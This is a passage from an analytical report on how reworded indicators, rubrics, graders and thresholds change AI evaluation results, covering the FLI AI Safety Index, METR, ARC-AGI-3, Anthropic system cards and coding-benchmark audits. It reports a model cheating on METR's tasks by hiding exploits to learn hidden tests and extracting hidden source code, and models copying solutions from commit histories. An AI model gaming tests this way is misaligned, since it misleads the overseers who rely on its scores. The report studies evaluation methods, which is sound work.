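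The claim of a decline is therefore well supported for Meta and OpenAI, which lost many points under an unchanged method and also withdrew specific information. A decline is likely for Mistral, whose flagship model went from open weights to closed. It is doubtful for Amazon, Anthropic and Google, whose scores fell by 2 to 6 points. In 2025, exchanges between companies and the team after the first round of scoring raised scores by nearly 10 points on average, so a little more or less effort by a company's staff could produce a drop of 2 to 6 points.

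We cannot tell from the published scores how much of any company's change came from its own conduct and how much from the new indicators. Separating the two would again require scoring the companies' 2024 performance on the new indicators. That would be hard now, because the companies were answering different questions in their 2024 reports. Nobody had asked them about synthetic data or organisation charts, so their silence on those subjects in 2024 cannot count as a refusal.

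### The FLI AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies on their safety practices. For the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), seven experts graded six companies in six domains. The domains have stayed nearly the same since then, apart from some renaming. The number of indicators within them has changed in each of the last two editions:

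| | Summer 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Current harms | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Existential safety | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Governance and accountability | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Information sharing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| **Indicators in total** | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Companies | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The largest change came in the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which has ten indicators on information sharing, up from six in the previous edition. One of the ten is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. The July edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) kept all 35 indicators and added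 two on current harms, covering major safety incidents and the military use of AI.

The institute averages the six domain grades to get the overall grade, so each domain counts for a sixth, however many indicators it has. If the reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain equally, each of the ten on information sharing would count for 1.7% of the overall grade and each of the four on existential safety for 4.2%. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by contrast, adding four indicators on a topic would add four points to that topic's weight.

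The reviewers read a file of evidence on each indicator, decide for themselves how much weight to give each one, and give each company one letter grade per domain. Individual indicators are not scored. The institute averages the reviewers' grades and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

The institute argues that it can track companies over time because it keeps the indicators largely stable. This edition retained 35 of 37, so its indicators were much more stable than those of the 2025 transparency index. But stable indicators are not enough to track companies, as the grades for risk assessment show. That domain had the same six indicators in December 2025 and July 2026, yet six of the eight companies in both editions got a lower grade. Anthropic and OpenAI fell from B to C+, and Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from D to F. Google DeepMind stayed at C+, and only Meta improved.

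The companies may have become worse at assessing risks, or documented their latest models less thoroughly. The panel also changed. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left, Robert Trager joined and six reviewers stayed. The institute fairly describes the panel's membership as largely unchanged, but not every reviewer grades every domain, so a few people may decide a grade. Suppose four reviewers give a company 3, 2, 2 and 1 on the four-point American scale, for an average of 2.0, or C. If the reviewer who gave the 3 leaves and a successor gives the same evidence a 1, the average falls to 1.5, which the institute would publish as D+. Turnover is greater over longer periods. United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert Tech Giants Fail Crucial Safety Test* records that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D+ in 2024. Both had a C in July 2026, but only four of the seven original graders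 were still on the panel.

The evidence given to reviewers also changed. For July 2026 the institute added summaries of state laws in California, New York and Illinois as context. A reviewer who has just read what a law will require may well judge a voluntary disclosure more severely, even though the summaries were not meant to set a grading standard. The survey also supplies evidence, and the group of companies answering it changed between runs. xAI answered in December but not in July, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Meta answered only in July, and rose from sixth to fourth. These moves may be due to the companies' conduct, the extra or missing evidence, or both.

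The effect of the two added indicators is just as hard to trace. According to the July report, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral all pursue military work, yet the reviewers explicitly weighed such work only for Anthropic, where they criticised it. Anthropic's grade for current harms still rose from C+ to B−. The other evidence may have improved enough to outweigh the criticism, or the reviewers who raised it may have given it little weight. An outsider cannot work out what the grade would have been without the new indicator.

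Small changes can also look larger than they are. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, crossing the boundary between C+ and C, and the scorecard marks the drop with a downward arrow. The text of the same report still lists OpenAI's grade as C+.

Anyone can recompute the transparency index's scores, because it publishes a result for every indicator and weights them all equally, but it kept only nine indicators. FLI kept nearly all of its indicators but doesn't publish enough for an outsider to recompute a grade. For example, Anthropic's six published letter grades average 2.55, while its published score is 2.66, because each letter covers a range. Outsiders can partly rerun FLI's index, since FLI publishes the evidence and the survey responses. A second panel could grade the same files, and the difference between the two panels' grades would show how much the results depend on the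 reviewers.

### The case for expert judgment

A safety index that used only yes/no indicators with fixed weights would still depend on judgments, made before the evidence is collected. Equal weights, for example, would treat a missing watermark and a series of deaths linked to a chatbot as equally serious failures. Reviewers can treat them differently, and can also respond to problems that nobody foresaw when writing the indicators. In July 2026, the reviewers marked companies down for weakening their earlier pledges to pause development. No indicator covers broken pledges as such, and a checklist might have recorded only that each company had a published safety framework.

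The history of the transparency index supports this argument. The team rewrote its indicators partly because companies could earn points for empty statements, which an expert would have given no credit. Companies also learn from checklists what to write. In 2025 the team included sample answers with its questions, and Wan and colleagues found that almost every disclosure by IBM, the top scorer, followed the format of those samples. IBM did disclose things that no other company does, so its score doesn't only reflect presentation. Still, copying a format is less likely to work with a panel that can ask whether the content matters.

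Discretion can even help with continuity, because reviewers can give a new kind of harm weight under an existing indicator without the publisher having to change the list. But the meaning of the grade then shifts without any visible change. FLI partly acknowledges this, describing a tension between letting experts weight the indicators as they see fit and keeping the grades consistent.

Keeping individual grades confidential probably helps reviewers be frank about companies their universities may have dealings with, but it also makes one common criticism impossible to settle. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models. If each indicator's grades were public, readers could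 check whether Mistral lost points for things an open developer cannot control or for ordinary shortcomings, such as having no published safety framework.

FLI could answer much of this without identifying anyone. Six reviewers sat on both of the last two panels, and FLI could publish the average change in their grades for each domain. If those six also lowered their grades for risk assessment, the change of panel would no longer be a good explanation for the fall. They might still have become stricter over those seven months or weighted the same six indicators differently.

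## Rewording indicators, rubrics and thresholds

An evaluator can keep an indicator's name but change what it measures by rewriting the definition of success, the grader's rubric, the threshold that triggers action, or the question people are asked. Stricter reviewers can also change what a grade means, even when the list of indicators stays the same.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task it completes half the time. The result depended mostly on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting a bug in the test environment, or by using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden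 source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Tasks the model completes within the rules |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Success in the attempts without cheating |
| Success | Over 270 hours | – | Tasks the model completes by any means |

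The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and both come from the same attempts. To see how this can happen, suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, solves it honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if METR discards the cheating attempts. The task is therefore beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule, within it under the second and exactly at it under the third.

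Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well in those attempts as in the others. That may be wrong, because a model may cheat mainly when it can't find an honest solution. Discarding also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

METR had not changed its rule. All three treatments give the same number for a model that never cheats, so the choice between them had little effect on scores while cheating was rare. Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same kind of scaffold, so the choice now decided the result.

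The standard rule also depends on detecting cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as a success. A better detector would therefore lower a model's horizon even if the written definition stayed the same. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If an evaluator adds an instruction not to read the test files, the model may make an honest attempt where it would have cheated, and some of those attempts will succeed.

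According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the figure of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. That ranking is correct under the standard rule, but it does not show that Sol is less capable than Mythos, because Sol may have taken shortcuts on some tasks it could have solved honestly. The standard rule is probably the right one for someone deciding whether to use the model for ordinary programming, since they have no use for a program that only appears to work. Someone worried about misuse may care less about whether the model kept to the rules, because breaking into a system is itself a dangerous skill.

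METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. So its judgment that Sol falls short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement did not rest on the time horizon. By publishing all three estimates, METR at least let readers compare Sol with earlier models on the old definition and see how much the result depended on that definition. To recompute the estimates, readers would need METR's verdict on each attempt, including whether the model cheated.

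### Median players in ARC-AGI-3

METR published its three estimates together, whereas the ARC Prize Foundation changed a definition of success in April 2026, after it had published scores. Its benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, measures capability, not safety, but the scoring rule is public, so readers can see exactly what the change did. The benchmark puts a model into small turn-based games without telling it the goal. Each game has several levels, and the score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time.

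*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives the original formula. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, then

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1

The foundation tested ten members of the public on each game and used the second-best person as the baseline. A model that needs 40 actions where that person needed 10 scores 6.25% on that level. Later levels in a game count for more, and the total score is the average over all games.

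On 14 April, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) recorded that the baseline had changed from the second-best person to the median person, and that the maximum score for a level had risen from 100% to 115%. At release, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. In the revised version of the foundation's paper, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%.

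The new formula raises scores unevenly. Suppose the second-best person finishes a level in 10 actions and the median person in 15. A model that takes 40 actions now scores (15/40)², or 14.1%, which is 2.25 times its old score. A model that takes 10 actions rises only from 100% to the maximum of 115%. The change therefore helps a model that finishes many levels inefficiently more than one that finishes a few levels efficiently.

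The gain also varies between levels. ARC Prize takes the median over the people who completed the level, using the slower of the middle two if their number is even. If only two or three people completed a level, the baseline is still the second-best person. If all ten did, it moves to the sixth-best. So the change can raise a model's score more on levels that were easier for people.

Either effect could have put Opus ahead of Gemini, but the totals don't show which one did. The same changelog entry lists new versions of several games, so runs after that date may differ from earlier ones in more than their scoring. Anyone with the number of actions each model and each person took on each level can apply both formulas to the same run and separate the two.

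The foundation first chose the second-best person as the baseline to exclude a single outlier while still setting a high standard, and it capped the score at 100% so that one accidental shortcut could not distort a whole game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* argues that one unusually efficient run could still set the old baseline, and that one bad level could lower the score of an otherwise good performance. It describes the resulting increase in scores as marginal, which is fair in absolute terms, although the published score for Opus doubled.

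The meaning of the scale changed more than these tiny scores suggest. A score of 100% used to mean matching a strong human player and now means matching a typical one. In the example above, a model that needs as many actions as the median person gets 100% on the level under the new rule but 44% under the old one. This matters more now that models score well. In September 2026 the foundation reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a score of 62.7% for that model on its standard set-up. The same run would have scored lower, perhaps much lower, against the old baseline of the second-best players.

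### A new grader for conversations about suicide and self-harm

Judging whether a chatbot responded well to someone in distress leaves much more room for interpretation than counting actions, so the evaluator uses a rubric to settle what counts as a good response. Anthropic tests its Claude models with multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, and reports the share in which the model responds appropriately throughout. It publishes the results in system cards, which describe a developer's tests of a new model.

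In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported 82% on this test. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 98%, the best result so far. But when Anthropic's own experts read Sonnet's transcripts, they found problems that the automated grader did not check for. The model sometimes referred users to a crisis service late or not at all, and it presented itself as an alternative to a helpline. It also asked for details of injuries without clinical reason and affirmed users' fears about seeking help.

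For the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic split the grader into two, one for suicide and one for self-harm, to take better account of these concerns. The Mythos card also gives new scores for the two older models:

| Model | Old grader | New graders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% (±12) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% (±10) | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% (±9) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% (±11) | 64% (±14) |
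| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% (±4) | 76% (±12) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 94% (±7) |

*Section 8*, a published summary of the card's appendix, attributes the improvement from 64% to 94% to the updated graders. The card contradicts this, because both figures come from the new graders. Both older models scored lower under the new graders, Opus by 18 points and Sonnet by 22. If Anthropic had published only the new result for Mythos, readers would have compared its 94% with Sonnet's old 98% and concluded that Mythos was slightly worse, when it scores 18 points higher than Sonnet on the new graders.

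The margins of error are wide because the test is small. The percentages and margins all fit a test of 50 conversations per model, which would mean Sonnet went from 49 appropriate conversations to 38. The card does not specify whether Anthropic re-graded the saved conversations or ran them again. If it re-graded them, at least 11 changed from pass to fail, and the new rubric and some grader noise account for the whole drop. If it ran them again, some of the drop may be chance, because the model will have answered differently. A controlled experiment on the rubric's wording would grade one fixed set of saved conversations with both versions and include Mythos. Without a score for Mythos on the old grader, nobody can tell whether the new rubric affects it as much as the other models.

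The improvement may be smaller than it appears, because Anthropic revised the rubric after reading what Sonnet had done wrong. The new graders therefore look for faults already known in the older models, and Anthropic had also planned to work on these behaviours in training. Mythos may have new faults that the new rubric misses, just as the old rubric missed Sonnet's. The revision was still clearly right, because a model that leaves a suicidal person without a helpline number should not score 98%, and keeping the old grader for comparison would have hidden the problem.

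The three oldest models have scores only from the old grader. Haiku 4.5's 90% there can't be compared directly with Mythos's 94%, because Opus and Sonnet each fell by about 20 points when the graders changed, and Haiku could have fallen just as far. Rescoring two predecessors makes a new model comparable with those two, but not with earlier models that weren't rescored.

### Other updates in the Mythos card

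The same card contains other changes with similar effects. Anthropic had tested whether its coding tool Claude Code refuses malicious requests by running 49 prompts ten times each. With the tool's standard protective instructions in place, Opus 4.6 refused 99.59% of the time. For Mythos, Anthropic added 12 harder cases. On the enlarged set, Mythos refused 96.72% of the time and Opus 4.6 refused 83.31%. If the card had not reported the second Opus figure, the Mythos result would have looked like a decline.

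One can estimate how hard the new cases were. If Anthropic again ran every case ten times, and Opus refused the old ones as reliably as before, it refused about 20 of the 120 attempts on the new ones, or one in six. Mythos failed to refuse about 20 times in total, so even if all of those failures were on new cases, it refused about five in six attempts on them. The new cases, which include requests to create ransomware, make up a fifth of the enlarged set and account for nearly all of the fall in Opus's score.

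A reader who looks up the wrong row in the older card could miss this change. Opus scored 83.20% on the original 49 prompts without the protective instructions, which is coincidentally close to its 83.31% on the enlarged set with them.

The older models' scores on political requests also changed, but the Mythos card gives no cause more specific than "evaluation updates". The test measures how often a model refuses to help with paired requests from opposing political sides. Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 4.5% in its own card to 9.0% in the Mythos card, while Opus 4.6's fell from 4.5% to 4.0%. The test also includes each model's public system prompt, which Anthropic can revise separately. Mythos refused 13.5% of the time, which is three times Sonnet's original rate but only one and a half times its updated rate. Anthropic has open-sourced the test, so an outsider could run the published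 version on any of these models that is still available.

Sometimes the old rubric was wrong. Anthropic and Gray Swan found and corrected grading errors in a benchmark of attacks on agents, and Anthropic warns in the card that the numbers may differ from those in earlier cards. After such a correction, the new score better estimates what the indicator was supposed to measure, so the old scores should be replaced, not just linked to the new ones.

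Anthropic could still compare models on a wholly new test by running an older model on it. For Claude Opus 5, it added multi-turn conversations about election integrity and also ran them on Opus 4.8, which gave more failed and borderline responses than Opus 5. This shows progress between those two models but can't extend the series to earlier ones.

### Thresholds in a company's safety framework

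A rubric sets out how to score a model's behaviour, and a threshold is the score at which a decision follows. Several AI companies have published safety frameworks in which they name dangerous capabilities and promise to act when a model reaches a certain level. Each threshold has a condition and a promised response, and the company can reword either.

Anthropic reworded the condition for CB-2, a threshold for chemical and biological weapons in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In outline, a model previously reached this threshold if it could help threat actors create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Under the new condition, described in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that otherwise only a few world-leading specialists could provide. Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

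The new wording appears to be stricter than the old. A model might halve the time a trained team needs to develop a weapon but leave the team dependent on its own specialist. On a plain reading, that model meets the old condition because it helps the team, but fails the new one because it doesn't replace the specialist. The opposite case is hard to construct, because a model that can replace the specialist also helps the team.

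Anthropic's description could still be accurate if its staff had always taken "help" to mean the kind of help only a rare expert could give. All earlier verdicts would then stay the same under the new wording. The company could show this by applying both wordings to the models it has already assessed. An outsider who knows only that Opus 4.8 was found to be below the new threshold can't tell whether it is below the old one.

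Anthropic offers a partial answer by arguing that Opus 4.8 does not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview. If Mythos was below the old threshold, a model that is no more capable in any relevant way must be below it too. But Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos on two of the chemical and biological tests, which covered evading the screening of orders for genetic material and predicting properties of RNA. Anthropic discounts these results, perhaps rightly, but its argument then depends on that judgment as well as the comparison.

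Companies have also changed the responses they promised. In July 2026, FLI's reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pause pledges. Axios reports that the panel called the changes "moving the goalposts" and said they had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The exception makes sense if one expects a competitor with weaker safeguards to take the lead during a pause, because stopping alone would then make no one safer. A critic could reply that the company could have foreseen this when it made the pledge, and that a promise to pause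 has little value if it lapses whenever pausing would put the company at a disadvantage.

The panel's charge is convincing for the pledge. A company may have good reasons to withdraw a promise, but it can't call the withdrawal a clarification. The charge is plausible but unproven for CB-2, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how its staff applied the old wording. The timing adds to the doubt. Companies wrote their first thresholds before they had seen models close to reaching them, so some revision was inevitable. But a company that rewrites a threshold when its models are already close to it has the same problem as an evaluator who chooses a definition after seeing the results.

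Companies revise their thresholds, so a statement that a model has not crossed one means little unless it names the version of the framework. In its judgment about GPT-5.6 Sol, METR names version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so readers can look up the condition it meant.

### A broader question about the use of AI

Surveys are the simplest example of how rewording can change an indicator's meaning, because a survey consists almost entirely of its wording. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. Until late 2025, it asked about using AI to produce goods or services, and then it broadened the question to cover any business function. About 10% of firms answered yes to the old question in late 2025, and about 18% answered yes to the new one.

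A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements and answer suppliers' letters, but bakes its bread as before, would truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. A chart that joins the two series shows AI use rising by four fifths within weeks, although the bakery did nothing new. Some firms will have started using AI in that time, but probably too few to account for much of the rise.

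The old question is suited to finding out whether AI is changing how firms make things, and the new one to finding out how many firms use it at all. The new wording may also be easier to answer, since a manager no longer has to decide whether bookkeeping counts as part of production.

Re-grading is impossible after this kind of change, because a saved "no" from the bakery doesn't show whether it used AI for advertising. Multiplying the old figures by 1.8 wouldn't work either, because the ratio surely differs between industries and probably changes over time. The bureau would have to put both questions to comparable firms in the same weeks, for instance by giving each wording to a random half of the sample.

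Safety evaluations have the same problem wherever they depend on people's answers. A company might truthfully deny having a policy when FLI's survey asks a narrow question, but report one when the question is broader. People who rate a chatbot's replies may also give different ratings if the evaluator first asks whether a reply is harmful and later whether it is inappropriate. The old ratings cannot be converted into answers to the new question, but the raters can rate the saved replies again.

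### Listing the cases that change sides

Evaluators often announce a new wording as a clarification, a correction or a routine update. An outsider can check such a description by listing the cases that pass under one wording and fail under the other. Where saved answers exist, the evaluator grades them under both versions and counts four groups. Suppose the result for 100 replies to people in distress is:

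| | Passes new rubric | Fails new rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Passes old rubric | 70 | 10 |
| Fails old rubric | 10 | 10 |

The model scores 80% on both rubrics, so a chart would show no change, even though a fifth of the replies switched between pass and fail. The ten that newly fail may be warm in tone but offer no helpline, while the ten that newly pass may be curt but give the number immediately. The indicator would then have shifted from measuring sympathy to measuring referral.

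If the new wording changes the result for hardly any cases, it was probably a clarification. If the cases that change all move in one direction, the standard became stricter or more lenient, and reading them shows in what respect. If many cases move in each direction, that suggests the indicator now measures something else, and the evaluator should probably rename it.

Some verdicts change by chance, because a language model used as a grader does not always grade the same reply the same way. The evaluator can measure how often this happens by grading the same replies twice with the old rubric. If 4 verdicts in 100 change between those two runs, then 5 changes in 100 under the new rubric are no evidence that its meaning is different, but 20 are.

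If no model has come near a threshold yet, there may be no saved answers to grade. One then has to invent cases, such as the model that speeds up a team without replacing its specialist, and ask the company to judge each under both wordings. Invented cases are also useful for rubrics, because saved answers show only what past models did, and the old and new wordings may differ mainly on behaviour that no model has shown so far. Before METR tested Sol, for example, a set of attempts by models that rarely cheated would have contained few cases where the treatment of cheating mattered.

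## Deciding whether to change an indicator before the cycle ends

If an evaluator finds a fault in an indicator halfway through a cycle and changes it, they can no longer compare the remaining models with those already tested. If they leave it alone, they have to give the remaining models scores they know are wrong.

There is a good case for leaving a faulty indicator unchanged until the cycle ends, because a fault that affects all models equally does not distort the comparison between them. If ten prompts are so garbled that every model fails them, every score is a little too low but the gaps between models are right. A revision can distort those gaps, and Costa calculates that bridges of six or seven models can reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more. The replacement may also be no better. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, switched its public dashboard from the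 coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro because, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, models were approaching the maximum score on older tests. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken.

Comparable scores are of little use if they no longer measure the hazard. Naphade (2026) argues in *AIR-BENCH Live* that a fixed safety benchmark captures the risks of its publication date, after which new laws leave its list of harms incomplete and developers' defences adapt to its prompts. Faults can also affect some models more than others. As models improve, they fail fewer of the sound items, so the faulty ones make up more of their remaining failures. In image recognition, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that between 31% and 48% of the top five models' errors, depending on the analysis, were on images that an audit had flagged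 as mislabelled.

Which case is stronger depends on what is wrong with the indicator and how good the evidence for it is.

### Errors in items and graders

The best-documented errors are in capability benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix 500 real problems from open-source Python projects and checks each fix with hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that weren't part of the task.

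The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked because its model kept failing them. Even so, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%, are flawed. If no model could pass any of those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was already 80.9%.

Auditing the answers marked as failures mostly finds grading errors that make scores too low. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) looked for errors in both directions in nine benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules. In one office task, an agent must schedule requests with gaps of at most an hour, but the grader allows gaps of up to 24 hours, so it accepts schedules that break the rule. The more dangerous error is the one that makes a model look safer than it is, which is lenient grading in a refusal test and overly strict grading in a test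 of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking.

In July 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended five months earlier. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Closer review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The best model must have passed some of the broken tasks, because it had already passed 80.3% of the benchmark and only 72.6% would remain without the 200. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, and models may pass some of the overly strict tests by guessing or remembering the details they require.

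FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, needed even more repairs. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores rose for all models after the repairs, but the ranking stayed similar. The faults therefore mattered little for ranking models but a great deal for measuring their mathematical ability. In the hardest tier, 19 of the 50 problems were faulty. A perfect model that lost the point on every one of them would have scored only 62%.

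To show that an item is wrong, Xiao and Cai require the specific case, the passage or record that contradicts the official answer, and a check that correcting the fault changes the grade. A strong model's failure on the item is not enough. They rejected one proposed correction as a false alarm and left others unresolved, including some in PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether a model can tell that an agent has violated a policy. Its stricter test set contains 60 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels. Any judge that gives identical inputs the same answer must disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 labels, but the conflict alone doesn't show which labels are wrong.

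This standard is harder to meet in many safety tests than in mathematics, where a reviewer can prove that an answer is wrong. Reviewers may reasonably disagree, for example, about whether a reply enables fraud. If they disagree when applying the existing written criteria, changing the verdict is closer to a redefinition than a correction.

### A test that nearly every model passes

A test is saturated when the differences between current models are no larger than the noise. With 200 harmful prompts, for example, a lead of 97% to 94% can fall within the margin of error.

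*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four sets of harmful prompts in Stanford's HELM Safety suite. Across 81 models, three of the sets had average pass rates between 92% and 94%. The fourth, HarmBench, averaged 67% and was the only one that still separated the models well.

Dropping the three saturated sets would make the results depend on HarmBench, which measures something broader than refusal. About a quarter of its items ask for copyrighted text, and results on those depend largely on what the model memorised in training. Stewart and colleagues found that direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios and copyright requests behave as related but distinct dimensions. An evaluator who removes saturated indicators should therefore check what the remaining ones measure.

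A benchmark's age is poor evidence that it is saturated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, of which 29 were highly saturated. Among benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were highly saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, but the difference was not statistically significant.

An evaluator also needs to know why models pass. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores on AIR-BENCH Live only because moderation filters on the developers' servers blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Both also had perfect scores on the older version. Harder prompts would not necessarily help, because the test was measuring the filter. To test the model itself, the evaluator would need access without the filter.

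Saturation is less of a reason to drop a safety test than a capability test. Developers aim for near-perfect refusal, and a test that every current model passes can still reveal a regression if a later model scores 85% where earlier ones scored 98%. It can also still distinguish between weaker models.

### Signs that items have leaked

If a model can recite an item, that is strong evidence that it saw the item in training. For its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's ID.

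Recitation doesn't show how much the leak raised the score. One clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 points in total. The true effect could be smaller, because some of those solutions may have been lucky guesses, or larger, because memory may also have helped on ordinary problems.

Comparing scores on leaked and withheld items gives a better estimate of a leak's effect. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses that OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of those it couldn't, the opposite of what a leak would produce. The withheld problems might be easier, though, which could hide the effect of a small leak. Running another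 developer's model on both groups would help rule that out.

Models can sometimes find the answers in the test environment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. An evaluator may be able to fix this by removing the histories, but can't remove answers that a model learned in training.

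Leakage at least errs on the side of caution in a test of dangerous capabilities, where it makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but in a refusal test it makes the model look safer than it is.

### A risk that no indicator covers

The evidence for a new indicator should include a concrete harmful behaviour and a check that no existing indicator would detect it. AIR-BENCH Live does something similar with legislation. Its software searches 16 government and policy sources for clauses that name a harm a prompt could test. It proposes a new category only if no existing one fits, and people review the proposals. This process raised the number of categories from 314 to 335, with additions such as the theft of model weights and autonomous cyberattacks.

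A clause in a law shows that a government is worried about a harm, but not that models cause it. Incident reports and transcripts are stronger evidence that they do. But waiting for an incident would defeat the purpose of testing for the most serious harms.

A new risk justifies adding indicators but not changing the old ones. Naphade added 21 categories and also rewrote every existing prompt, then ran 14 models on both versions with the same grader. The average English score fell by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, and from fourth place to ninth, while Llama 3.3 70B's score rose slightly. The new categories make up only 6% of the set, so most of Kimi K2's fall must come from the rewritten prompts. If Naphade had only added the new categories, users could have continued the old series of scores and reported the new risks separately.

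### How far the score can move

An evaluator can work out whether faulty items matter before deciding what to do about them. In a suite of 500 items, each is worth 0.2 percentage points. If 3% of them (15 items) are faulty, correcting their verdicts can move a model's score by at most 3 points, so a model that scores 78% could have a true score anywhere from 75% to 81%. The faulty items could then change a decision that depends on whether the model reaches 80%, but not one with a threshold of 90%.

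The model's results on the faulty items narrow the range. If it failed nine of the 15 and passed six, corrections can add at most 1.8 points and subtract at most 1.2. The score then can't exceed 79.8%, so correcting the items can't take it over the threshold. Another model that also scored 78% but failed all 15 could reach 81%.

Correcting an indicator can change the gap between two models by twice as much as it changes either model's score. If model A failed all 15 items and model B passed them, and the correction reverses every verdict, A gains 3 points and B loses 3, so the gap changes by 6 points.

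This calculation has three limits:

- It requires an audit of every item. If the evaluator checked a random sample of 100 and found three faulty, the rate in the whole suite could plausibly be as high as 8.5%, and the score could move by that many points.
- It works only for faults in separate items. Xiao and Cai found that the grader for a set of 96 tax questions in LegalBench deleted decimal points, so that it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Correcting this one fault raised the scores of three models by more than 80 points each.
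- It ignores sampling error. A score of 78% on 500 items has a margin of about 3.6 points, so a model 2 points below a threshold is not clearly below it even if every item is sound.

### Four ways to respond

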